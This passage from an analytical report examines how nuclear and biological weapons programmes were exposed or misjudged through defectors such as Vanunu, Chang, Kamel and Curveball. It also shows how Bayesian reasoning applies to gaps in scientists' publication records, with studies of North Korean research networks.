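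According to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, Alibek was later raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine and hoped to sell its products to the American government's emergency stockpile. He also said that a biological attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people. His financial interest is a reason to trust what he told debriefers in 1992 more than what he told audiences later, though it does not mean he was wrong about the 1980s.

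### Mordechai Vanunu's photographs

The whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu took his story to a newspaper. According to his indictment, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction*, he worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985. He lost the job, apparently because his employers suspected him of pro-Palestinian views, and left Israel in January 1986 with films and notes.

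Many experts already thought that Israel had nuclear weapons. Vanunu could tell them about the underground plant where he had worked, which extracted plutonium and made bomb parts. *The Sunday Times* sent reporter Peter Hounam to Australia to meet him. Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu* that a mistake would have badly damaged both his career and the newspaper.

The paper therefore had specialists test the story before publishing it in October 1986. British and American nuclear scientists questioned Vanunu closely, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986). Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, studied the transcript and the roughly 60 photographs. He concluded that Israel had been a fully fledged nuclear weapons state for at least a decade.

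The experts tested whether a technician's descriptions and pictures were consistent with each other and with how such a plant would have to work. An impostor would have found that consistency very hard to fake. It was still not strictly corroboration, because the photographs came from the same man as the story. The Israeli government's response provided some independent confirmation. Its agents abducted Vanunu before the article appeared, and prosecutors charged him with revealing the centre's "top-secret wings", which confirmed that he had worked there and had access to secrets.

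The size of the arsenal is much less certain. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* gave the scientists' estimate as 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times the previous figure. Vanunu had not counted the weapons, so the scientists based their estimate on how much plutonium the reactor could make. According to the paper, Israel had probably raised the reactor's power from 26 to 150 megawatts. By a common rule of thumb, a reactor of this kind makes a little under one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running 300 days a year, it would make about 7 kilograms at 26 megawatts, enough for one or two bombs, and about 40 kilograms at 150 megawatts. The higher power would explain much of the tenfold increase, but a photograph of a plutonium plant cannot confirm the reactor's power.

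Vanunu's disclosure did not end the Israeli programme. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent the first 12 in solitary confinement (Arms Control Wonk, 2004).

### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan

American officials had worried about Taiwan since the early 1970s. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Taiwan opened its nuclear research institute in 1965 next to a military research centre. The institute's reactor, which started in 1973, was the same Canadian model that India used to make plutonium for its first test. In 1974 the CIA judged that Taiwan was keeping a weapon option "clearly in mind" and could build a device in about five years.

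Taiwan repeatedly promised to stop. In September 1976, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo said it would not extract plutonium, but the Taipei Times (1999) reports that it did so. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* reports that inspectors found suspicious activity at the institute in 1977. In 1978, an American team saw signs of a secret enrichment programme, and Chiang gave another assurance.

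Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director in Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme, was reporting to the CIA. In January 1988 the United States brought him out of Taiwan. According to a State Department document, American officials thought his information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him as the source. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that by March, under American pressure, Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium extraction plant and had shut down its largest research reactor.

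Chang's information had a much quicker effect than Pasechnik's, probably because it went to the United States. Taiwan relied on American protection against China and could hardly refuse American demands. American officials also had a decade of inspections to compare his account with and a specific plant to ask about.

Some confirmation comes from Hao Pei-tsun, a former chief of Taiwan's general staff, whose published diary refers to the work. The Taipei Times (2000) quotes him as saying that Taiwanese researchers had simulated nuclear tests on a computer. It is harder to establish how close Taiwan wanted to come to having a weapon. The State Department document describes a wish to be able to build a device within a few months, without a specific intention to build one. *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* (Lo and Chung) reports Chang's later claim that Taiwan planned to carry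 small nuclear weapons in the spare fuel tanks of its fighter jets. He made the claim in a book of interviews almost 30 years after he left, and it would need support from someone who worked on the aircraft.

Chang has said he feared "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons", according to the Taipei Times (2017). That may be sincere, but because he spied on his own country, he has a reason to remember his motives favourably.

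### Asgari and Amiri

Ali Reza Asgari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister, disappeared in Turkey in February 2007. JTA reported that an Israeli newspaper, citing one unnamed American official, claimed he had told the CIA about secret uranium enrichment with lasers and chemicals. Nothing about his post suggests that he had worked on enrichment, and Iran had already admitted to laser experiments in 2003. Iran International's *Missing IRGC General Alive and Living In US* reported 17 years later that he was living in America. If so, he probably defected, but that does not confirm the newspaper's claim about what he told the CIA.

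Shahram Amiri, an Iranian scientist, went home in July 2010 after about a year in the United States. Unnamed American officials then said that he had been a CIA informant inside Iran for several years. According to the Taipei Times (2010), they said he had provided "significant, original" information, including how a Tehran university had become the secret headquarters of the nuclear effort, and had been a source for a 2007 American intelligence estimate. But the Inter Press Service cited Philip Giraldi, a former CIA officer, who said that Amiri had admitted to having no direct knowledge of the programme. Another unnamed official called him a "low-level scientist".

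No published evidence settles how valuable Amiri was as a source. The officials who praised him had just seen him return to Iran and had reason to show that the operation had been worthwhile. Those who played down his importance may have wanted to limit the embarrassment or the danger to him. Iran executed him in 2016.

The press linked both men to a CIA operation to get Iranian specialists to defect. The Los Angeles Times (2007) quoted officials who said that none of the defectors was essential to the programme or could describe all of it. In 2026 Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, told *The New Yorker* that he had offered scientists a new life in America and warned them that they might be killed if they refused. According to the article, quoted in Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists*, a more senior official confirmed the outline of his account. A person recruited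 under such a threat has an unusually strong reason to tell the recruiters what they want to hear.

The operation as a whole may still have worked well. Hvylya reports that Gary Samore, a former American official who worked on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, said the CIA's information was nearly as detailed as blueprints, although he could not trace any of it to a single defector. Several people who each know one building can be more useful than one senior defector.

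### Access, proof and delay

Pasechnik, Vanunu and Chang had all worked in the places they described, and outsiders could check at least part of what each man said. Vanunu brought photographs, which were especially important because no foreign inspector could enter the Israeli plant. Chang may have taken blueprints, according to Taipei newspapers cited by the Los Angeles Times in March 1988. Outsiders checked Pasechnik's account through visits and, much later, Soviet documents.

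By contrast, from 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. After the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, these agents reported that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never found where such work could be taking place. Looking for facilities can therefore help expose a false insider, even one with a convincing story.

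| Insider | Earliest date for the programme | When the insider left or spoke | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik | 1928; secret expansion approved at the end of 1971 | October 1989 | 61 years; about 18 from the expansion |
| Alibek | As for Pasechnik | Autumn 1992 | 64 years; about 21 from the expansion |
| Vanunu | Weapons by 1976 at the latest, in Taylor's judgement | October 1986 | At least 10 years |
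| Chang | Institute founded in 1965 | January 1988 | Up to 23 years |
| Asgari | Weapons-related work under way before the end of 2003 | February 2007 | More than 3 years |
| Amiri | As for Asgari | Before the end of 2007, according to unnamed officials | Unknown |

The dates are rough. Taiwan's institute may have opened before anyone there worked towards a weapon, and Chang was passing on information for some time before he left, so the CIA waited a shorter time than the table suggests. The table also leaves out programmes that no insider has exposed, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

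The delay arises partly because someone who joins a secret project as a junior scientist may need ten or fifteen years to reach a post where they can see all of it. Alibek spent 17 years in Biopreparat before he left. Insiders also need a reason to talk and a chance to do it. Vanunu spoke after he lost his job, and Pasechnik could walk into an embassy in Paris only because the Soviet government had let him travel to France.

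## Why did Iraqi defectors both expose and mislead?

Good and bad testimony can be compared unusually fairly in Iraq because foreign investigators could search the country after the 2003 invasion and check defectors' claims. In 1991 an engineer revealed a uranium enrichment programme that American intelligence had missed. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law confirmed more of Iraq's past work but also said, correctly, that the weapons no longer existed. Between 2000 and 2003 other Iraqis described laboratories and projects that did not exist, and the American government believed them.

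Some of the false accounts were detailed and technically sound, so analysts could not have caught them by close reading alone. They needed physical evidence and confirmation that the source had worked where he claimed. In the worst case they had neither, and relied on what they already expected Iraq to do.

### The engineer and the calutrons

Under the cease-fire that ended the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), went in to find them.

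That spring a young Iraqi electrical engineer defected and told American officials about a huge enrichment effort. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he had trained abroad and gone home in May 1990 to bring his family out, but the government pressed him into secret work. He said Iraq was using calutrons, an old type of magnetic separator. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that most American experts had expected centrifuges.

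The United States already had some physical clues. In 1989 customs officers had seized 27 large vacuum pumps bound for Iraq, and experts guessed they were for enrichment. According to one official, particles collected from Western hostages Iraq had held near nuclear sites were also a sign of possible calutron use. American officials did not treat the particles as conclusive until they had more direct information.

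David Kay led the inspectors who found the machines, and he credited satellites and luck. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), he recalled that the first inspection found almost nothing. As that team was leaving, an American photo interpreter saw Iraqis digging up objects beside Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre. He recognised their shapes from a bombed site that nobody had linked to nuclear work. In June 1991 Kay's team followed the objects from one military base to another and filmed a convoy carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

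Kay does not mention the engineer in this account, but he may have unknowingly benefited from the engineer's information. He explains that intelligence services would share a conclusion drawn from a human source without revealing the source. The engineer could describe what Iraq was building, and satellite images could show where some of it was that week. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three secret enrichment programmes.

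Inspectors confirmed what the engineer had reportedly said about two sites, the pilot work at Tuwaitha and the production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. According to press reports, he also said that Iraq had made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors' best estimate was 3 kilograms at most. One official told the Bulletin that the engineer had "no first-hand knowledge" of the quantity, and compared him to a car worker who fits one part and says the car can do 150 miles per hour. Like the insiders in the previous section, he was reliable about the places he knew but not about the project's overall progress.

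*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that the programme had employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. A project of that size should have left many personnel signals. Kay found that most of the scientists he met had trained in the West, and that Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the work, had stopped attending conferences at CERN, the European physics laboratory where he had once worked. In hindsight his absence was a clue, but Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and restricted foreign travel, so an Iraqi physicist who wasn't working on a bomb might also have stopped attending.

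### Personnel files in a car park

In September 1991 another defector told the inspectors' backers where Iraq kept its nuclear documents. A senior Pentagon official told the New York Times that the tip identified the building in Baghdad and the room. When 44 inspectors tried to leave with the papers, Iraqi soldiers trapped them in the car park for four days. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* reported that the inspectors slept in cars and buses and kept their files, videotapes and film.

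On 24 September Iraq complained to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff (United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991)). Inspectors could use such files to learn who had worked on the programme, what each person specialised in and whom to question next. Satellites could not provide this information, and a defector could name only the colleagues he knew.

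Iraq's complaint had some merit. Ordinary factories also employ metallurgists, and a name in a captured file could draw a foreign intelligence service's attention to an innocent person. During the first two days of the siege, inspectors had read some of the documents to the State Department by satellite phone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991), the UN ordered them to stop when it found out.

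The scientists who had stayed in Iraq were also at risk from their own government. In June, American officials had tried to keep the first defection quiet because they feared Saddam would put the remaining nuclear scientists under close surveillance (Los Angeles Times (1991)). Surveillance would also have made it harder for American intelligence to contact them.

Kay warned that autumn that the know-how "remains firmly in the hands of the Iraqi personnel", as the Los Angeles Times quoted him in *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*. Inspectors could blow up a plant, but the people who had designed it would still be in Baghdad. He was right, but eleven years later American analysts gave his point too much weight.

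### Hussein Kamel

On 8 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had run the organisation that developed and made Iraq's banned weapons, and the government evidently wanted to release information about them before he did. The government claimed that Kamel had hidden this information and that it now wished to disclose everything, which MEES's *The Political Scene* (1995) found unconvincing. On 20 August, as inspectors were preparing to leave Iraq, officials took them to a farm that supposedly belonged to Kamel's family. The IAEA reported that more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes there held documents on every category of weapon.

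Iraq later admitted that before the Gulf War it had made about 30,000 litres of biological agents and filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them. American intelligence had estimated no more than 1,000 litres. Iraq also presented documents about a failed crash programme to build a nuclear bomb, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003). UNSCOM called the six months one of the most eventful periods in its history for obtaining information (UNSCOM, 1995).

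Kamel deserves only part of the credit. Early in 1995, before he defected, inspectors had confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that in 1988 the country had imported far more growth medium (nutrients for growing bacteria) than its civilian industry could use. His defection made further denial pointless, but much of the new information came from a frightened government rather than from Kamel himself.

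On 22 August, Kamel spoke for about three hours in Amman with Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, and two other officials. According to their record, UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995), he confirmed that Iraq had developed its centrifuges at Rashdiya, a site that Iraqi officials still refused to acknowledge. He said that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers and that staff had taken documents home. He also said, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." Iraq had kept the blueprints and some of the moulds for making missiles.

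The inspectors had reasons to doubt Kamel. He first said that Iraq had destroyed the weapons after inspections began, then said it had destroyed them before. Several times he merely agreed with what he was asked. When Ekeus suggested that there had been 25 biological missile warheads, for example, Kamel said yes. He also denied that Iraq had started a crash programme to make a bomb out of reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had admitted it.

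But Kamel's statement that the weapons had been destroyed was more credible because it went against his interests. He was publicly calling for Saddam's overthrow, and a hidden arsenal would have strengthened his case. He may have wanted credit for disarming Iraq, since he said he had personally ordered the chemical weapons destroyed, but that motive seems weaker, especially as he volunteered that launchers and blueprints remained.

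Kamel was right. American-led investigators under Charles Duelfer reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and probably its remaining bulk agent soon afterwards. Iraq did this secretly, which helps explain why inspectors told Kamel they could find no trace of the destruction.

The public did not hear this part of his testimony for more than seven years. FAIR's *Star witness on Iraq said weapons were destroyed* notes that until 2003 Kamel was best known for exposing Iraqi deception. *Newsweek* published the statement in its 3 March 2003 issue, less than three weeks before the invasion, and said that inspectors had kept it quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. A CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", and most American media ignored it, according to Democracy Now!. Nobody could ask Kamel to clear up his contradictions, because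 Saddam's secret services had killed him after he went home in early 1996, trusting assurances from Baghdad.

### Curveball

After inspectors left Iraq in 1998, Western agencies were desperate for new sources. One was an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, whom the Americans code-named Curveball. He said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants to evade inspectors, that one plant had started production as early as 1997, and that he had been present at an accident that killed several of his co-workers.

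Germany's intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him. The Germans would not let the Americans question him and said he refused to talk to them.

The DIA branch that handled the reports saw itself as a conduit and left analysts to judge their credibility. CIA analysts found the information plausible, but nobody on the American side checked whether Curveball had worked where he said he had. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, which draws on the later official investigation, American contractors even reproduced his design and found that "it works". But a competent chemical engineer can design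 a workable laboratory that nobody has built. Experts had also tested Vanunu's story for technical consistency, but he had brought photographs from inside the plant as well.

Several people did have doubts about Curveball:

| When | Who had doubts | What they noticed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A US defence official working with the CIA, who met him once | He spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none, and seemed hung over | The official told colleagues informally, and sent an email about the hangover the day before Colin Powell's UN speech |
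| Early 2001 | The Germans | He was "out of control" and they could not find him | CIA weapons analysts saw the messages and went on using his reports |
| 2001 | Two foreign services | Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile plants supposedly took | Analysts guessed that the wall was a temporary Iraqi deception |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service that received his reports | He was inconsistent and sometimes behaved like a fabricator, though much of his story seemed true | Analysts remained confident |
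| Autumn 2002 | A German official, over lunch with a CIA division chief | He had had a breakdown and might be inventing things | The division chief said he passed this on, but accounts of what followed conflict |
| December 2002 | A CIA officer in the same division | His reports got better while he needed help to settle in Germany, and he became less helpful once he had residency | A weapons analyst argued heatedly that he was reliable |

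Before Curveball, American agencies had said that Iraq could have biological weapons. In their joint estimate of October 2002, they said with "high confidence" that it had them. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, the two main official American investigations, by the Silberman-Robb commission and a Senate committee, found that this claim relied mainly on Curveball.

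After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and Curveball picked out parts he said resembled those he had described. In May 2003 the CIA called the trailers probable weapons plants, so for a while his story seemed to have physical support. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, more than a year after the war began.

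### Khidhir Hamza and the Iraqi National Congress

Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who had worked on Iraq's nuclear programme, left the country in the mid-1990s. In 2000 he published a memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker*, and in the summer of 2002 he told a Senate committee that Iraq could have enough enriched uranium for three bombs by 2005. Investigators later found no revived nuclear programme.

The inspectors had heard a warning about Hamza in 1995, when they showed Kamel a document connected with him. Kamel and the agency's inspector both thought it was a forgery, and Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar" who had been useless and was always looking for promotion. Kamel was a poor witness, since he was a former boss with a grudge and had himself been wrong about the crash programme that evening. A better reason to doubt Hamza is that by 2002 he had been abroad for years and could not have known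 at first hand what Iraq was doing.

The Iraqi National Congress was an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. Its representatives in Washington introduced the DIA to a source who said in February 2002 that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was making things up, and in May the DIA issued a warning to that effect. But it failed to withdraw his original report, so analysts began using it again in July. They included it in the October estimate, and Powell relied on it at the UN without knowing that the CIA had dismissed the source almost a year earlier.

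### Scientists who would not talk alone

The scientists still in Iraq could have settled some of these questions. In 1991 Kay's inspectors learned a great deal from them, because many spoke excellent English and got caught up in technical conversation. After one made a serious slip, the Iraqis insisted on speaking only Arabic and providing the translation themselves.

The most revealing conversation was with Jaffar. Near midnight, while the country was still denying that it had a weapons programme, he told the inspectors that Iraq could have built a bomb if it had wanted to, and explained how. Kay thought nobody could have learned the details from a book. He also thought Jaffar, cut off from Western colleagues, wanted the inspectors to know how good he was.

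When inspectors returned in November 2002, the Security Council gave them the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to take families abroad. Many scientists would not talk without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, told the Council that inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week.

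American officials took scientists' refusals to be interviewed in private or abroad as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but scientists with nothing to hide also had reason to refuse. Saddam had killed his own son-in-law after the man talked to inspectors. Without a tape or a government witness, a scientist could not prove afterwards what he had kept to himself. Leaving the country might also have endangered relatives who stayed.

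Suppose that nine in ten scientists would refuse if Iraq had weapons, and seven in ten if it had none. An analyst who initially thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability of weapons from 50 per cent to only about 56 per cent after one refusal. Further refusals would add less than they seem to, because a single government order or a shared fear could explain them all. Fear of talking outlasted the government. In the autumn of 2003 many Iraqis told the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which was searching for weapons, about threats and intimidation.

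### Why analysts believed the wrong people

Curveball needed asylum, Hamza had a book to sell, and the Iraqi National Congress wanted a war. Those motives justified caution, but the engineer who defected in 1991 and Kamel also depended on foreign protection, so analysts who rejected every source with a motive would have rejected the true accounts too. A more useful test is whether a claim serves the source's interests. Curveball's claims served his, while Kamel undermined his own campaign against Saddam by saying that Iraq had no weapons left.

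Analysts also overestimated how many sources they had. Circular reporting happens when one source's claim arrives by several routes and appears to come from several independent sources. For example, the CIA received three reports from an allied service about an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger, all based on the same forged documents. At least two allied services were passing on what Curveball said, so one service's report did not corroborate the other's.

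The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. The three besides Curveball had each provided a single report. One was the man the CIA had already dismissed, and another took back his story in October 2003. The CIA division chief who heard the German doubts over lunch did not think them very important, because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence.

If three independent sources each have an even chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in eight. If all three are repeating one man's story, the chance is one in two. A hundred reports from that man do not improve the odds unless somebody checks some of them.

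British intelligence had similar trouble. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 found that postwar checks had cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources on Iraq. It also judged the reports about mobile production, which had come through an ally, seriously flawed.

Earlier experience shaped much of what the analysts believed. They had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and were determined not to be fooled again. When satellites could not find the mobile plants, the analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding them. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker even treated years of fruitless UNSCOM searches as a sign that the plants were well hidden, so a failed search could no longer count as evidence that they did not exist.

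In 1991 American analysts accepted an account that contradicted their expectations, probably because inspectors in Iraq could check the engineer's claims within weeks. When Curveball's reports arrived, no inspectors were there, and his account fitted what the analysts already thought.

The same expectations distorted evidence about Iraq's nuclear specialists. The October 2002 estimate listed efforts to reassemble them among the signs that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. It said that many of the staff at a planned magnet factory had worked on centrifuges before the Gulf War, which seemed suspicious because centrifuges need magnets. They had actually worked on calutrons, which need enormous magnets, so they were a natural choice for a magnet factory whatever its purpose.

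The investigators found that Iraq had kept trained biologists who could have worked on weapons, but no direct evidence that it planned a new biological weapons programme after 1996. Kay had been right that the scientists would keep their know-how, and they still lived in Iraq and needed jobs.

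## Can gaps in the scientific record be measured?

A computer can count missing papers quickly, but the count means little unless analysts know how often scientists stop publishing for ordinary reasons. American analysts faced the same difficulty when they saw Iraqi specialists reassembling in 2002, and they gave too little thought to how often an innocent factory would look the same.

Since about 2012, several teams have searched large collections of papers for signs of nuclear or military work. They have learned a good deal about who works with whom in countries already under suspicion. But they mostly studied existing papers rather than missing ones, and no team reports finding a previously unknown programme.

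### What a silence is worth

Suppose a country has 10,000 research groups with skills useful for a weapon, and 100 of them are working on a secret project. That 1 per cent is the base rate, meaning how common something is before an analyst considers any evidence. Suppose also that a group on the project stops publishing with probability 0.6, and any other group with probability 0.1. Then 60 of the 100 groups on the project stop publishing, and so do 990 of the 9,900 others. An analyst who lists every group that stopped publishing will have 1,050 names, and only 60 of them, about 6 per cent, will be working on the project.

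Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds, or the odds before the evidence, are 1 to 99 here. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a sign if a secret project exists divided by its probability if none exists, here 0.6 divided by 0.1, which is 6. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, or the odds after the evidence, of 6 to 99, which is 6 chances in 105.

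The answer changes a great deal if innocent groups hardly ever go quiet:

| Chance of silence with a project | Chance of silence without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a project, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | About 6 per cent |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 | About 9 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 | About 38 per cent |

Even if every secret project stopped all its scientists from publishing, the probability that a silent group is doing secret work would rise only from 6 to 9 per cent. If instead only one in a hundred groups without secret work fell silent, it would rise to 38 per cent. An analyst therefore gains more from studying why ordinary scientists stop publishing than from studying secret projects.

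The starting estimate matters as much as the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks a project 30 per cent likely, and then sees a silence with a ratio of 6, should raise that estimate to 72 per cent. Flerov had already calculated how a bomb might work, so he started with much higher odds than a stranger to the subject would have.

A sensible base rate for a real country is hard to choose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 paper, counts ten states that specialists widely believe have acquired nuclear weapons, but notes that the public would not know about work hidden well enough. The base rate for a single research group is lower than the rate for its country, because even a state building a bomb employs most of its chemists on something else.

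The rule also lowers the odds of a secret project when a group keeps publishing. In the first example, a group on a secret project keeps publishing with probability 0.4 and any other group with probability 0.9, so normal publication has a ratio of about 0.44 and cuts the odds by more than half. Peierls relied on this kind of evidence when he found that German physicists were still giving their usual lectures.

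### How long a gap has to be

Some gaps happen by chance. If a group averages two papers a year and they appear at random, the probability of a year with none is about 14 per cent (e⁻²), and the probability of two empty years in a row is about 2 per cent. A scientist who averages one paper a year would have to publish nothing for almost five years before the probability of a chance gap fell to 1 per cent. Papers tend to come in bunches, for example at the end of a grant, so long gaps are more common than they would be if papers appeared at random.

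An analyst can notice within a year or so that a busy laboratory has stopped publishing, but may need several years to notice that one person has. By then a project could be well advanced. Combining several people's publication records makes a gap detectable sooner, which is one reason the silence of American fission physicists was so noticeable.

Counting papers by subject as well as by author can help separate bomb work from other war work. When physicists leave for radar work, their papers on every subject decline, while the few who stay still publish on any subject. Censorship of one subject stops papers on it even from people who still publish on others. Suppose that a country's physics papers fall by half in two years while its fission papers fall from 40 to none. If fission had followed the general trend, about 20 papers would have appeared, so their absence suggests a decision about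 fission in particular. But the decision could be a precaution, as it was in America in 1940.

### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios of several signals together is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that, once we know whether a project exists, seeing one signal does not change the probability of seeing another.

The seven fluorine chemists from the first section all stopped publishing within a year. If each silence had a ratio of 6 and all seven were independent, the combined ratio would be 6 to the seventh power, or about 280,000, which would turn almost any prior into near certainty. But one company with a new refrigerant could have hired all seven, or one ministry could have cancelled the grant that paid them, so the seven silences together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

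Different kinds of signal can overlap in the same way. Suppose scientists withdraw from conferences in 60 per cent of groups with a project and 12 per cent of groups without one, a ratio of 5. Multiplying this by the ratio of 6 for silence gives 30, which raises a 1 per cent prior to 23 per cent. But people who move to industry or change fields tend to stop both publishing and attending conferences. If 90 per cent of silent groups with a project also withdraw, and 75 per cent of silent groups without one do, the withdrawals contribute a ratio of only 1.2. The combined ratio is then 7.2, and the probability is about 7 per cent.

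A second signal is more useful if it comes from a different part of the project and has different innocent explanations. If seven chemists had stopped publishing, hiring a bearing engineer would therefore add much more evidence of a project than an eighth chemist who stopped publishing.

### Why scientists go quiet

Most innocent causes of silence leave some other trace, so an analyst can look for it before counting a gap as suspicious.

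| Cause of the silence | What an analyst should find if the cause is innocent |
|---|---|
| Retirement or death | An obituary, an emeritus title or a successor in the post |
| A job in industry | A named employer with real products and customers |
| A patent application | The application itself, which most patent offices publish about 18 months after filing |
| A change of field | Papers by the same person on a new subject, often with new co-authors |
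| Publication delay | Later papers whose submission dates fall inside the gap |
| A lost grant | Lower output across the whole department |
| A move to local journals | Papers in the home language that foreign indexes leave out |

None of these traces is conclusive, because a state can invent an employer or keep a professor's name on a staff list. A series of sound papers on a new subject is harder to fake, because someone competent has to do the research.

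Industry jobs are the hardest case because a company's confidentiality agreement and a ministry's secrecy order have the same effect on publications. In artificial intelligence, companies hold back results so routinely that a gap in a researcher's publications may be very weak evidence of secret weapons work on its own.

People may also become less visible because others are watching them. Times Higher Education, in *Western universities urged to rethink Chinese military ties*, repeated a report in *Nature* that the Thousand Talents Plan, China's scheme for attracting researchers back from Western institutions, had "gone underground" as participants feared that the FBI was targeting them. An analyst who noticed names disappearing from the scheme could easily have mistaken the effect of American investigations for the start of a secret project in China.

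### Studies of countries already under suspicion

The published studies look for expertise and connections between people, and do not estimate how likely a gap in publications is with or without a project. Kas, Khadka and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment*, proposed that networks of scientific work could show countries' nuclear capabilities and relative positions. Such a map is a plausible guide to which countries could build a weapon, but a poor guide to which are building one, because a strong civilian programme needs much of the same expertise.

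North Korea has attracted the most attention. Pollack and LaFoy (2018), in *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations*, collected publications that North Korean scientists wrote with foreigners between 1958 and April 2018. The James Martin Center, a California research institute on weapons proliferation, published the study. China was the most common partner country, with Germany a distant second. In a first assessment, Pollack and LaFoy judged that at least 100 of the publications had identifiable significance for weapons, other military uses or dual-use (civilian and military) technology.

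The subjects vary a good deal in how alarming they are. One area of concern was uranium purification, in work with Romania in 1991–92. This work would have shown a reader at the time that North Korea was interested in the process, but the country also needed purified uranium to fuel its reactor. Other areas included carbon composites, precision machine tools and special heavy vehicles. In Michigan Public's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018), Pollack said that his "personal favorite" was automotive research, which included a paper on steering control. North Korea carries its long-range missiles on very large trucks, but a civilian truck maker would want better steering too.

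The study was most useful for enforcing sanctions. UN resolutions forbid giving North Korea technical training or help related to banned items, so a joint paper can be evidence of a breach even if it reveals nothing new about the weapons. The study could not show what North Korean scientists were doing without foreign collaborators, or which of them had stopped publishing.

Baxter, Hastings and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Intangible Technology Transfer in North Korea’s Nuclear International Collaboration Networks*, traced such partnerships over fifty years through several thousand articles in nuclear-related fields. They found that North Korea changed its partner countries as politics and sanctions changed, and gradually combined core nuclear research with engineering. A cluster of institutes also formed, with links to each other and to foreign partners. Changes like these could be a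 useful signal because one person's retirement hardly affects a whole network. But the researchers already knew that North Korea had conducted a series of nuclear tests, which makes it easier to see a strategy in the pattern.

Analysts find much less in sources from inside North Korea. King's College London's *North Korean scientists* (2017) describes a search of more than 29,000 papers published there for signs of chemical or biological weapons work. The search found 33 papers of potential interest, most of which gave no further information about their authors or institutes. The researchers also found that North Korea usually does not name the nuclear and missile scientists who receive state honours. They linked about 1,200 people to places or organisations of possible concern, but such a link is weak evidence about any one person.

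The King's researchers cite a separate count of only 318 North Korean articles in the Web of Science, a major international index. The two collections may cover different periods, but an analyst who used only the index would have missed nearly everything North Koreans published at home. A chemist who moved from foreign to domestic journals would have appeared to stop publishing.

The choice of search terms also matters. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) used technical keywords in its searches because artificial intelligence has no single agreed definition. A keyword count can fall simply because scientists have started to call their methods something else.

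### Papers under false addresses

A scientist can also go on publishing and give a false employer. In that case a search for missing papers will find nothing wrong.

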